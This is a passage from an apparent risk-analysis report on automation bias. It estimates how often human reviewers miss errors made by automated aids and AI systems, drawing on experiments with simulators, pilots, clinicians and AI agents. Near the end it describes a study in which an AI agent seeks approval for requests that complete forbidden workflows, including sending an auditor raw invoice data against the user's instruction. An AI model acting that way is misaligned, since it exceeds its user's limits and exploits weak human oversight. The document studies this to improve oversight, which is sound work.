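An aid's actual reliability is how often it is right. Its stated reliability is the figure the reviewer gets from a supplier, a manager or the screen. Its perceived or apparent reliability is the reviewer's own estimate of how often it is right, and this estimate probably affects how hard the reviewer checks.

An aid's actual and apparent reliability can differ widely. In Skitka's first study, the aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct directives. She gave the students no figure, and their average estimates afterwards were 81% and 82%. They believed the aid failed almost one time in five, yet they had let through about half of its errors, so modest expectations clearly don't guarantee careful checking.

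Students who thought the aid erred more often made fewer errors themselves. Their estimates of how often it gave a wrong directive had a correlation of −0.44 with commission errors and −0.35 with omission errors. For their estimates of how often it failed to announce an event, the correlations were −0.28 and −0.32, which could be due to chance.

Skitka's text contradicts these figures by describing the students who found the aid most reliable as the least likely to err, and it calls the overall picture "somewhat contradictory". The table is more believable. It correlates errors with the students' estimates of the aid's failures, so a negative correlation means that students who trusted the aid more made more errors. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate also committed more errors of both kinds in the same table, which is consistent with this reading.

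The correlations don't prove that trust caused the errors. Students who caught more of the aid's errors saw more evidence of its failings, so good checking may have lowered their estimates. Commission errors also correlated more strongly (0.66) with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines such estimates while varying how long people use an aid and how conspicuous its errors are. It distinguishes sensitivity (whether estimates rise and fall with the aid's reliability) from calibration (whether they match it). Skitka's students were badly calibrated, with estimates off by about 13 percentage points. Their results can't show how sensitive they were, because they all used the same aid.

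Stating the aid's reliability seems to work well when people can see the figure as they decide, as they could in the written scenarios. These data are less useful for drawing a curve, because Skitka gives the top level as 90% in some places and 99% in others, a tenfold difference in error rate.

### Experiments that vary the aid's reliability

The classic experiment is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. The system's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed either high or low for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for the others.

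After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. The miss probability therefore depends on more than average reliability. An aid that is steadily right 90% of the time may make people less watchful than one whose reliability varies around the same average, but this difference may not matter much when people have no other task.

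Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, varied the level of reliability more directly. In two studies, people flew by hand while monitoring several aircraft displays for failures. As reliability increased, people trusted the automation more and monitored it less well. At realistic levels of reliability, their monitoring was severely impaired. Monitoring also got worse with experience of the system and when the display was more demanding to monitor. Bailey (2004), in a dissertation on the same question, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, found that people who reported more trust in automation and more frequent use of it were worse monitors overall.

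People rely on an aid less as its reliability falls, but they may still rely on it when they would do better to ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, citing work by Wickens and Dixon (2007) among others, suggests this can happen when reliability is below about 0.75.

The same threshold appears there as a d′ of 1.35. This is a measure from signal detection theory of how well a detector tells signals from noise. For an aid that misses signals as often as it raises false alarms,

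reliability = Φ(d′ / 2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(0.675) is 0.75, so the two figures agree.

How reliable an aid must be to be worth following depends on how well the person does without it, so 0.75 isn't a universal limit. Goddard's GPs, for example, did worse on their own than an aid that was right only 70% of the time. The threshold is still a reason not to assume that the miss probability falls to the unaided error probability as soon as an aid becomes mediocre.

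### After a good run and after a failure

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tracked how people's trust and checking changed as they gained experience with an aid. The researchers expected two feedback loops. In the first, each correct diagnosis would raise trust and reduce checking, and people would check less and less because doing so causes no harm while the aid is right. In the second, a failure would lower trust and increase checking, and would have a stronger effect than a correct diagnosis.

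They divided the 88 students into four equal groups. Two groups met a wrong diagnosis at the very start. The aid then gave five or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one that ended the session. These are the results, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts:

| Aid's record before the final wrong diagnosis | Students who followed it | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right | 6 of 22 | 27% | 13% to 48% |
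| 20 right | 3 of 22 | 14% | 5% to 33% |
| 1 wrong, then 5 right | 0 of 22 | 0% | 0% to 15% |
| 1 wrong, then 20 right | 2 of 22 | 9% | 3% to 28% |

Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its final wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). The risk ratio is 0.22, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.97, so seeing an early failure may have prevented nearly all of these errors or hardly any. One of Bahner's 2008 studies had found a similar benefit.

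A longer run of correct diagnoses didn't make the error more common. When the aid hadn't failed early, the rate was lower after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Perhaps 20 cases are too few to have an effect. An aid that is right only 86% of the time would still get 20 in a row right about 5% of the time, so a student can't tell from such a record whether the aid's reliability is 90% or 99.9%.

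The researchers tracked trust and checking in the two groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses. In the group without an early failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, then fell sharply after the wrong diagnosis to slightly below where it had started. In the other group, trust fell sharply at once, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure.

Students who had seen the aid fail early kept checking it more thoroughly even as their trust in it recovered. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify its later, correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for students who hadn't seen an early failure. A manager who surveyed the first group late in the session might have wrongly concluded that the failure no longer affected them.

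Rates from experiments with a single, first failure may therefore be too high for reviewers who have already caught the aid in an error. But seeing failures isn't always enough to make reviewers catch later ones, since Skitka's students each faced 12 and continued to miss many. The experiments also differ in feedback. In the life-support simulation, the warning light stays red after a wrong repair, so students find out that something was wrong. Skitka mentions feedback on performance only for the practice trials.

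A reviewer who gets no such signal has to catch an error to learn from it. If the miss probability is 0.6, the reviewer misses an average of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 errors before catching the first. With an aid that errs once in 100 cases, the first catch takes about 250 cases on average. The experiment also lasted only hours, so the caution it produced may fade over months of routine work.

### An aid has two reliabilities

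A single reliability figure combines the aid's accuracy when it flags a component with its accuracy when it doesn't, though reviewers experience the two situations differently. In the earlier example, where 1% of components were faulty and the aid was right about 95% of all components, only 16% of its flags were right. It was right about 9,405 of the 9,410 components it didn't flag, or 99.95%. A reviewer may reasonably learn to doubt the aid's flags without ever questioning the aid when it flags nothing.

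Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on an aid's alarms, from reliance, which is taking its silence to mean that all is well. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* describes an experiment on how an aid's failures affect both behaviors while people track a target and monitor a system. If the two are independent, frequent false alarms should make people ignore alarms without making them check more carefully when no alarm sounds.

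In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse under a high workload.

This reverses the order in Skitka's studies, where people followed wrong directives more often than they missed unannounced events. Her lenient scoring of missed events may explain part of the difference. The tasks also differed. A wrong directive gives a busy person a specific action to take, whereas a false alarm on a monitoring display may mainly prompt another look. An analyst therefore can't assume that one kind of failure is always worse.

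*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines how an imperfect aid's error bias, the kind of error it tends to make, affects people's trust in the aid and dependence on it in a simulated drone collision avoidance task. This matters to designers because they can usually choose the bias. Lowering an alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and it also changes how likely people are to catch each kind of error.

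### A miss probability that depends on apparent reliability

Let r be the aid's apparent reliability and m(r) the miss probability at that level. The dependence model gives it a natural form:

m(r) = c(r) + (1 − c(r)) × N.

A reviewer's opinion of the aid doesn't change N, their error probability without it, so only c, the chance that the check fails outright, depends on the aid's apparent reliability, r. The multiplier is m(r) / N, where m(r) is the probability of a miss. If N is 0.10, a miss probability of 0.2 gives c = 0.11 and a multiplier of 2, while a miss probability of 0.6 gives c = 0.56 and a multiplier of 6.

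To explore the consequences, suppose that the miss probability rises by 0.4 each time the apparent error rate falls tenfold:

m(r) = 0.2 + 0.4 × log₁₀[0.10 / (1 − r)].

This gives 0.2 at a reliability of 90%, 0.6 at 99% and 1 at 99.9%, and the value should stay at 1 above that. The logarithm gives an improvement from 99% to 99.9% the same weight as one from 90% to 99%, which seems reasonable if people respond to how rarely they expect errors. The numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured the whole curve.

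Below an apparent reliability of about 0.75, the evidence suggests that people still rely on the aid somewhat, but it doesn't show how often they miss its errors. There are more data between 0.75 and 0.95, but they don't fit a single curve. Skitka's students rated the aid at about 0.81 and missed 53% of its errors, while the curve above predicts 9%. In the life-support simulation, the miss rate was 0% after an aid had been right five times out of six, 9% after 20 out of 21, and 20% after a perfect record. These rates rise with reliability, as the curve predicts, but the groups are small and the rates are far below the one in Skitka's study. An analyst should take the miss rate from an experiment that resembles the workplace and use the curve only to adjust it.

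Very little evidence covers aids with a reliability above 0.99, although many organisations would want an aid at least that reliable. At a reliability of 0.999, each participant would have to work through 1,000 cases on average to meet one wrong output. Experiments such as Bailey and Scerbo's deal with this by including a single failure, which provides one observation per person and leaves it uncertain how reliable the aid seemed to that person before it failed.

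### When a better aid is worth a less watchful reviewer

If apparent and actual reliability agree, the share of all cases that end in an uncaught error is

(1 − r) × m(r).

Improving the aid's reliability from 0.90 to 0.99 triples the probability that a reviewer misses an error, from 0.2 to 0.6, but uncaught errors fall from 2% of cases to 0.6%. The table applies the same curve to 10,000 cases. Its last column shows the uncaught errors if the aid only appears to improve and is still right 90% of the time.

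| Apparent reliability | Aid's errors if the appearance is correct | Miss probability | Uncaught errors if the appearance is correct | Uncaught errors if actual reliability is still 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.32 | 160 | 320 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 600 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 1.00 | 10 | 1,000 |

A genuine improvement in the aid reduces uncaught errors as long as the miss probability rises by a smaller factor than the aid's error rate falls. Large improvements almost always meet this condition, because the miss probability cannot exceed 1. With a miss probability of 0.2, the 90% aid leaves uncaught errors in 2% of cases. An aid that errs in fewer than 2% of cases will therefore leave fewer, even if its reviewer catches nothing.

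Small improvements in reliability are less safe because an increase in the miss probability can more easily outweigh them. Suppose a new version raises actual reliability from 0.90 to 0.92, but its release notes impress reviewers so much that the miss probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Over 10,000 cases, the aid's errors fall from 1,000 to 800, but uncaught errors rise from 200 to 240.

Even a large improvement in the aid can harm people if it doesn't extend to their kind of case. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 cases are unusual and that the aid at first errs in 10% of each kind. A new version eliminates the errors in ordinary cases but makes as many as before in unusual ones, so its actual overall reliability is 0.99. If reviewers respond to the overall figure, total uncaught errors fall from 200 to 60, but those in unusual cases rise from 20 to 60. Total harm could increase if errors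 in unusual cases are much more serious. An analyst should therefore calculate uncaught errors separately for the two groups whenever the aid's performance differs between them.

### Confidence signals for individual cases

Separate reliability figures for different cases could help reviewers too. In the follow-up to the Qazi trial, with 72 physicians, the group that scored 7.6 points higher saw both the language model's base accuracy and a signal of how much confidence each recommendation deserved. The trial can't separate the effects of the two, and a difference in scores doesn't give a miss probability for the curve.

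Telling reviewers an aid's base accuracy should change how reliable it seems in every case, while a case-by-case signal can direct their checking to the recommendations that are likely to be wrong. Suppose an aid with a reliability of 0.90 marks 8,000 of its 10,000 recommendations as high confidence, and 1% of these are wrong. The other 2,000 then contain 920 of the 1,000 errors. If reviewers miss 60% of the errors marked high confidence and 10% of the others, they miss 48 + 92 = 140 errors, compared with 200 without the signal.

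The benefit depends on the signal's quality. If the high-confidence mark carried no information, those 8,000 recommendations would include 800 errors, and reviewers who trusted the mark would miss 480 of them. They would also miss 20 of the 200 errors in the other recommendations, for a total of 500, two and a half times as many as with no signal. An organisation should therefore test the signal on its own cases before showing it to reviewers.

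### When the aid only seems better

In the last column of the table, apparent reliability rises from 0.90 to 0.99 while the aid itself stays the same, and uncaught errors rise from 2% of cases to 6%. An analyst who used 0.99 for both quantities would predict 0.6%, a tenth of the true rate. The risk model needs two separate inputs. If a is the actual reliability, the rate of uncaught errors is

(1 − a) × m(r).

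An aid can appear more reliable than it is. The supplier may have tested it on easier cases than the buyer's, or its early results may have been lucky. An aid that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting all of its first 20 cases right.

Reviewers may also overrate an aid because they don't see the errors they miss. With an actual reliability of 0.99 and a miss probability of 0.6, a reviewer notices an error in only 0.4% of cases, so the aid appears to be 99.6% reliable. The curve then gives a miss probability of 0.76, which makes the aid appear even more reliable. Repeating the calculation raises the miss probability to 0.85, then 0.93, then 1, where the reviewer catches nothing. With an actual reliability of 0.90, the same process stops at a miss probability of 0.25, because the reviewer still sees enough errors to stay alert.

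That spiral assumes that people judge an aid only by the errors they catch. Skitka's students evidently didn't, since they underestimated the aid's reliability, but they had also heard in advance that it would make mistakes. The spiral is more plausible for reviewers who have used an aid for months without hearing of its failures. Outside feedback, such as results from later audits or planted errors, would interrupt it.

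An aid can also become less reliable without users being told. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people worked with an aid that started at a reliability of 75% or 90% and then lost nothing, 5% or 10%. It estimates how large a loss would lead half of the people to report a failure over periods of 20 to 100 trials. The loss needed was smaller over longer periods. For periods from the middle of that range upwards, it was larger when the aid started at 90%.

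A decline in an aid's reliability is hard to notice partly because of chance variation. If an aid falls from 90% to 85% reliability, the expected number of errors in 100 trials rises from 10 to 15, but chance alone typically shifts the number by about three. Even someone who saw every error could easily mistake the decline for bad luck. Reviewers who miss some of the errors have less evidence, and until they notice the decline they keep checking the aid as if it were as reliable as before. If reliability falls from 99% to 95% and the miss probability stays at 0.6, uncaught errors rise from 0.6% of cases to 3%. If reviewers adjusted to the new reliability, the curve would give 1.6%.

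## Does making reviewers accountable lower the error rate?

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's decisions or performance to someone else. It reduced automation bias among students but had no significant effect when experimenters imposed it on airline pilots. This evidence is too limited to support a multiplier. The evidence is somewhat better for training people about automation bias, which has a provisional multiplier of 0.67 for commission errors but no multiplier for omission errors. Adding a second reviewer seems to help much less than several HRA methods assume.

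### Students and pilots

In the main experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students who had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Wilkins cites the paper's description of accountability as pressure to attend to more information and combine it in more complicated ways in a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019). On that view, accountability makes people more likely to carry out a check they might otherwise skip when using an aid. In the dependence model, it would lower c, the chance that the check fails outright.

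Wilkins reports that accountable and nonaccountable participants differed significantly but gives no error rates for the groups. A significant difference could be a fall from 50% to 40% or from 50% to 10%, so this result doesn't give a multiplier for the error rate.

Both kinds of accountability covered the aid's errors, which probably matters. A student has to catch some of those errors to defend their decisions as accurate. A reviewer who has to explain a backlog is also accountable, but has a reason to check less.

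Mosier, Skitka and Heers made pilots accountable in their 1998 experiment with glass cockpits, but this had no significant effect. One possible reason is that pilots already expect to answer for what they do in flight, so an experimenter can add little. Students who take part for course credit have nothing at stake until an experimenter holds them accountable. If so, the pilots are the better guide to how licensed or professionally trained reviewers would respond. However, a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

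### Feeling accountable

In the 1998 experiment, pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors. Burdick and colleagues had also reported in 1996 that people who perceived themselves as accountable showed less automation bias.

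Stein writes that internalised accountability "reduced" both kinds of error. The pilot data don't show that, because nobody assigned the feeling at random. Suppose that half of 100 pilots are conscientious and miss 20% of an aid's errors, while the other half miss 60%. Feeling accountable has no effect on anyone, but 40 of the conscientious pilots report it, compared with 15 of the others:

| Pilots | Number | Expected to miss a given error | Miss probability |
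|---|---|---|---|
| Feel accountable | 55 | 17 | 31% |
| Don't feel accountable | 45 | 23 | 51% |

If an airline made all 100 pilots feel accountable, they would miss 40% of the errors, as before, so an analyst would be wrong to take the risk ratio of 0.60 as the benefit of accountability.

Causation could also run the other way. A pilot who has just caught a false warning may feel more responsible for the flight than one who has just shut down a healthy engine. The pilots' accounts of their own thinking were also unreliable, since some reported remembering cues that had not been there. Mosier and colleagues also made the comparison after seeing the data, and researchers who search a questionnaire for answers that go with fewer errors will sometimes find one by chance.

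### Accountable for what, and to whom?

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the psychological research on accountability and found that only some kinds make people think more carefully. Accountability is most likely to help when people learn before they decide that they will have to justify themselves to an audience that cares how they reached the decision and whose views they don't know. Accountability imposed after the decision tends to make people defend what they have already done. Hall (2015), citing the same review, notes that accountability can amplify biases as well as weaken them.

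Accountability could increase commission errors when reviewers know the views of the people they answer to, particularly if the organisation has invested in the aid. A reviewer who knows that the manager trusts the system may find it easier to justify agreeing with it than overruling it. No experiment described here tested this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that the multiplier is below 1.

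Managers can judge reviewers by process (how they examined the evidence) or by outcome (whether the decision turned out well). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a handbook chapter, treats balancing the two as a recurring dilemma for managers who evaluate employees. Outcomes are a poor basis for judging people who check a reliable aid, because errors are so rare. If an aid is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who accepts everything has a 37% chance of a perfect record over 100 cases, while a careful reviewer who catches nine errors in ten has a 90% chance. Both will often appear faultless, though the careful reviewer will appear slower.

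Process accountability avoids that problem, but it can turn into a record of clicks. Most of Manzey's students who followed the wrong diagnosis could have produced such a record. A supervisor would learn more by asking the reviewer what the readings showed.

### Two later experiments

Wilkins found only two published experiments on accountability in people working with automation, the 2000 study of students and Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017). In the second, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable.

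Taken literally, this would be a strong effect. Suppose students err on half of the cases where the aid is wrong and on 5% of those where it is right. Their overall error rate is then 14% with the better aid and 23% with the worse one. If they behave the same way with both aids, the two rates can be equal only if they err no more often when the aid is wrong than when it is right, which would mean the aid no longer misled anyone.

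Less dramatic explanations are possible. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 13 students, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Accountable students may also have checked the worse aid more carefully than the better one. A gap can close because one group improves or because the other gets worse, so an analyst would need the error rates on wrong advice to know what happened.

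Wilkins's own experiment had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected to be interviewed about their decisions afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both players' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was the thesis's measure of accountability. The game tested cooperation rather than error detection, so it doesn't provide a miss probability either. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply a multiplier to years of routine work.

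The recent trials of clinicians using AI don't show whether accountability lowers the error rate. They varied the advice, explanations, warnings or time available, but not whether clinicians had to justify their decisions.

### Two people watching one aid

Sharing the job can weaken accountability, because each person can leave the checking to the other. Skitka tested this in her second study, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot watched the same screen while working on 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

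According to the published account of the crew study, pairs and individuals were equally likely to make either kind of error. Students missed 31% of the unannounced events on average. If the two members of a pair had noticed events independently, that average would imply a miss rate of about 43% for individuals and 19% for pairs, a gap of nearly 1.5 events out of six. The standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.4 events, so the study would almost certainly have detected a gap that large. It could have failed to detect a smaller benefit, such as half an event.

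Stein attributes the risk in team review to diffusion of responsibility, where each reviewer assumes someone else has checked. Skitka's result fits that explanation, but the co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic and saw the same misleading message as the pilots. A second reviewer who judges the case separately, before seeing the aid's output, might do much better.

People can hand responsibility to an automated aid, just as they can to a colleague. In Skitka's first study, students rated how far the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints. Their ratings correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. With 39 students, the 95% interval for the commission-error correlation runs from about 0.44 to 0.81.

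These correlations have the same weakness as the finding on the pilots' sense of accountability, since the students filled in the questionnaire after making their errors. Their belief that the aid made them more accurate had nearly the same correlations, 0.44 and 0.59. The answers to both questions may simply reflect how much each student relied on the aid.

### Training, instructions and reminders

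The second study also compared three sets of instructions, each given to about 32 individuals or pairs. The usual version told students they could verify the aid's directives, another told them they must, and the third also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Share | Ratio to usual instructions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
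| Can verify | 3.84 | 64% | 1 | |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 55% | 0.86 | 0.66 to 1.12 |
| Must verify, plus training on the errors | 2.59 | 43% | 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.89 |

The intervals are estimates from the published averages and standard deviations. The ratio of 0.67 is the combined effect of the training and the stricter instruction. Compared with students who had only the stricter instruction, the trained students had a ratio of 0.78 (interval 0.57 to 1.08). An organisation that already tells its reviewers to verify everything should therefore expect less than a one-third reduction from the training.

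Skitka's significance test makes the effect look more certain than it is. She reports an F statistic, the variation between groups divided by the variation within them, of 12.80, but the averages and standard deviations imply about 3.8. The variation between groups is about 12.6 before the division, so she may have reported that figure instead of F. An F of 3.8 is still significant, but the advantage of training over the "must verify" instruction is not.

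None of these measures significantly changed omission errors. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, and that reminder had no significant effect even on commission errors. This casts doubt on the explanation that trained students remember the lesson when they see a directive but have nothing to prompt them when the machine is silent. Perhaps people need to know why a check matters before a reminder helps, or perhaps they stop noticing a word that appears every time.

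### How often do people correct their own errors?

HRA methods often reduce an error probability because the person, or a colleague, may notice the mistake in time. Park and colleagues, whose reactor simulator study also covered automation, collected data on how often that happens. They combined Korean records of licensed crews training in full-scale simulators with two experiments in which people worked alone on simpler simulators, Rancor and the more complex CNS.

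They distinguish self-checking, when operators correct their own errors, from peer-checking, when another crew member alerts them. Adding up their figures across types of task gives:

| People | Simulator | Errors | Errors nobody corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed crews | full-scale, digital | 251 | 186 (74%) |
| Licensed crews | full-scale, analogue | 128 | 88 (69%) |
| Licensed operators alone | Rancor | 52 | 40 (77%) |
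| Licensed operators alone | CNS | 27 | 24 (89%) |
| Students alone | Rancor | 68 | 62 (91%) |
| Students alone | CNS | 82 | 82 (100%) |

In the digital control rooms, even licensed crews with colleagues to help them left about three-quarters of their errors uncorrected. That share could be too high if observers didn't count slips that operators corrected immediately. It also varied by task, at 44% for errors in gathering information and 87% for errors in carrying out actions.

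Some operators who corrected an error noticed it within seconds. Others found it only when the procedure took them back to the same task or to equipment that the error had affected. All three corrections in CNS were of this second kind. Park and colleagues think such corrections may depend more on how often a procedure repeats its checks than on the operator's expertise. A review process could likewise bring reviewers back to the evidence at a later step, whether or not they suspect an error.

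### Credit for a second checker

We can make a rough estimate of what peer-checking adds by comparing crews with people working alone. Park and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of checking combine by multiplication:

share uncorrected = share missed by self-checking × share missed by peer-checking.

Among licensed operators alone, self-checking failed 77% of the time in Rancor and 89% in CNS. Dividing the digital crews' 74% by these rates gives peer-checking factors of 0.96 and 0.83. Park and colleagues expect self-checking to fail even more often in a full-scale simulator. If self-checking always failed, the peer-checking factor would be 0.74, the most favourable value these data allow. The comparison is rough because the simulators, tasks and operators all differed.

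HRA methods give very different amounts of credit for a second person. The Cause-based Decision Tree, one of these methods, multiplies the HEP by 0.1 for self-review and 0.5 for extra crew:

| Source | Factor for a second person |
|---|---|
| IDHEAS, weight of 10 for missing or ineffective peer checking | 0.1 |
| THERP, low dependence, if the second person errs 10% of the time alone | 0.15 |
| Cause-based Decision Tree, extra crew | 0.5 |
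| THERP, high dependence, same person | 0.55 |
| IDHEAS, weight of 1.1 for lack of peer checking | 0.9 |
| Estimate from Park and colleagues' data | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Skitka's pairs | no significant effect |

The two IDHEAS factors are one divided by the weight for lacking a peer check, and they apply when no other weight does. HEART, by contrast, raises the human error probability slightly for each unnecessary extra team member, though a reviewer with a real job to do is hardly unnecessary.

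Self-review looks even more overrated. The Cause-based Decision Tree's two recovery factors together would leave 5% of errors uncorrected, about a fifteenth of the share that the digital crews left uncorrected. Park and colleagues conclude that multiplying by recovery factors may be reasonable but that the values may need adjusting.

All of these data concern people's own errors rather than an aid's. When a colleague sees an operator close the wrong valve, no machine has recommended closing it. When both reviewers see the same wrong recommendation, assuming high dependence is already optimistic, and nothing in these experiments supports a factor of 0.1.

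### Is an accountability multiplier justified?

An analyst should assume that accountability has no effect on the error rate (a multiplier of 1), particularly with professional reviewers, unless the organisation has measured the effect. The student experiment suggests that a multiplier below 1 is possible but doesn't show how far below. A ratio such as 0.60 from the pilot comparison, even if calculated from the real data, would mix the effect of feeling accountable with the character of the pilots who feel that way.

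Baseline HEPs in nuclear HRA come partly from licensed operators who already have to answer for their work. Lowering the HEP for their successors because they are accountable risks counting the effect of accountability twice.

The provisional 0.67 for training has a better basis, but the analyst has to apply it in the right place. Commission errors can't occur without an aid, so Skitka measured no unaided rate for them. If students without an aid would almost never have taken the wrong action on the same events, as the totals in her first study suggest, the rates of 64% and 43% are estimates of c. For a reviewer with an unaided error probability of 0.10, the miss probability after wrong advice falls from

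0.64 + 0.36 × 0.10 = 0.68 to 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.10 = 0.49.

With training, reviewers would let through about 97 of 200 wrong recommendations, down from 135. If the factor of 0.67 were applied to the unaided error probability instead, 133 would still get through and the training would appear useless. The benefit would be smaller if half of the aid's failures were silent. At the rates in Skitka's study, training would cut the errors in 100 unannounced events and 100 wrong directives from 95 to 74, a factor of 0.78.

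An analyst can still test whether accountability affects the result by running the risk model with c reduced by a third, an optimistic guess borrowed from the data on training. If a workplace has both training and accountability, the analyst should apply the reduction only once, because both are supposed to work by getting people to check.

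## Do these error rates apply to people checking today's AI systems?

People checking today's AI systems miss errors at rates as high as those in the older experiments, but nobody has shown that the multipliers from those experiments still apply. In experiments published in 2026, people supervising AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as give advice, failed to notice or stop between a quarter and nine-tenths of the problems they were shown. These experiments did not test people working without AI, so they provide miss probabilities but not multipliers.

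### How the laboratory differs from current use

| In most of the experiments | In current use | Likely miss probability in use, compared with the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The aid is wrong in about 5% to 50% of cases | It may be wrong in 1% or fewer | Higher |
| People use the aid for minutes or hours | They use it for months | Higher, unless they hear about the errors they missed |
| Many participants are students | Many reviewers are professionals | Lower for wrong advice in their own field, unclear for missing warnings |
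| A gauge or reference book settles the question | Often nothing does | Higher, but with a smaller multiplier |
| The aid gives a short alert or diagnosis | It gives a fluent explanation | Probably higher, unless the explanation makes checking easier |

The first difference matters because people who have seen an aid fail check it more carefully afterwards, as the students in Manzey's study did. A reviewer whose aid fails once a month rarely sees a failure that would prompt more careful checking.

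*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) provides the best evidence on professionals and explanations. It reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. Eleven were in healthcare, five in national security, and the rest in fields such as finance, public administration and personnel selection. Professional experience was the most consistent protection against automation bias. Knowledge of AI was a less reliable protection. In a study of 9,000 people classifying aircraft, those with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while those with the most knowledge relied on it more appropriately.

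Explanations often made people trust the AI more without helping them notice its errors. Complex explanations added to people's mental effort, and very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. However, one of the 35 studies found that explanations can reduce over-reliance under some conditions.

The lack of a reliable reference is harder to study, because experimenters need one to score the answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) illustrates the problem. In the study, expert scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One expert thought a criticism seemed correct but couldn't be certain because they had not read all the code. Another checked a point with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. If the tool and the AI reviewer tend to make the same mistakes, that check is less reliable than it seems.

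### Reviewers who could not judge the case alone

A risk ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the unaided error probability, so the limit is 10 when that probability is 0.10 but only 1.25 when it is 0.80. Some people who check AI output are probably closer to 0.80, such as a manager who approves a program they couldn't have written, or an official who approves a translation from a language they don't read.

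Suppose an aid makes 200 errors and c, the chance that the reviewer's check fails outright, is 0.39, as for Skitka's omission errors:

| Unaided error probability | Errors missed if the aid has no influence | Errors missed with its influence | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 90 | 4.5 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 139 | 1.4 |
| 0.80 | 160 | 176 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 194 | 1.02 |

The reviewer relies on the aid equally in every row. The multiplier shrinks because a reviewer who would catch few errors without the aid can miss only a few more with it. The reviewer with a multiplier of 1.02 catches just six errors out of 200, so a low multiplier is not a sign of vigilance.

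In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers wrote security-related code with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. None produced a fully secure implementation either way, and many didn't realise their code was insecure. The risk ratio for insecure code is therefore exactly 1, and it would have been 1 even if Copilot had doubled the number of flaws in each program.

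Estimating c instead of a multiplier doesn't solve the problem. With an unaided error probability of 0.95 and a miss probability of 0.97, c is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. But c would be 0 if the true miss probability were 0.95, and 0.8 if it were 0.99. Only a very large experiment could distinguish these values of c.

The baseline also depends on what people do when they can't judge a program. Those who approve it by default will miss every bug, while those who reject it by default will miss none and look like perfect reviewers. Experimenters therefore need to record how often people approve correct output as well as incorrect output. If people approve both equally often, they can't tell correct output from incorrect, whatever the miss probability.

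Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recorded both. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an AI agent, six of them unsafe. Some of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. For example, a user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked permission to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoices. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information:

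| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

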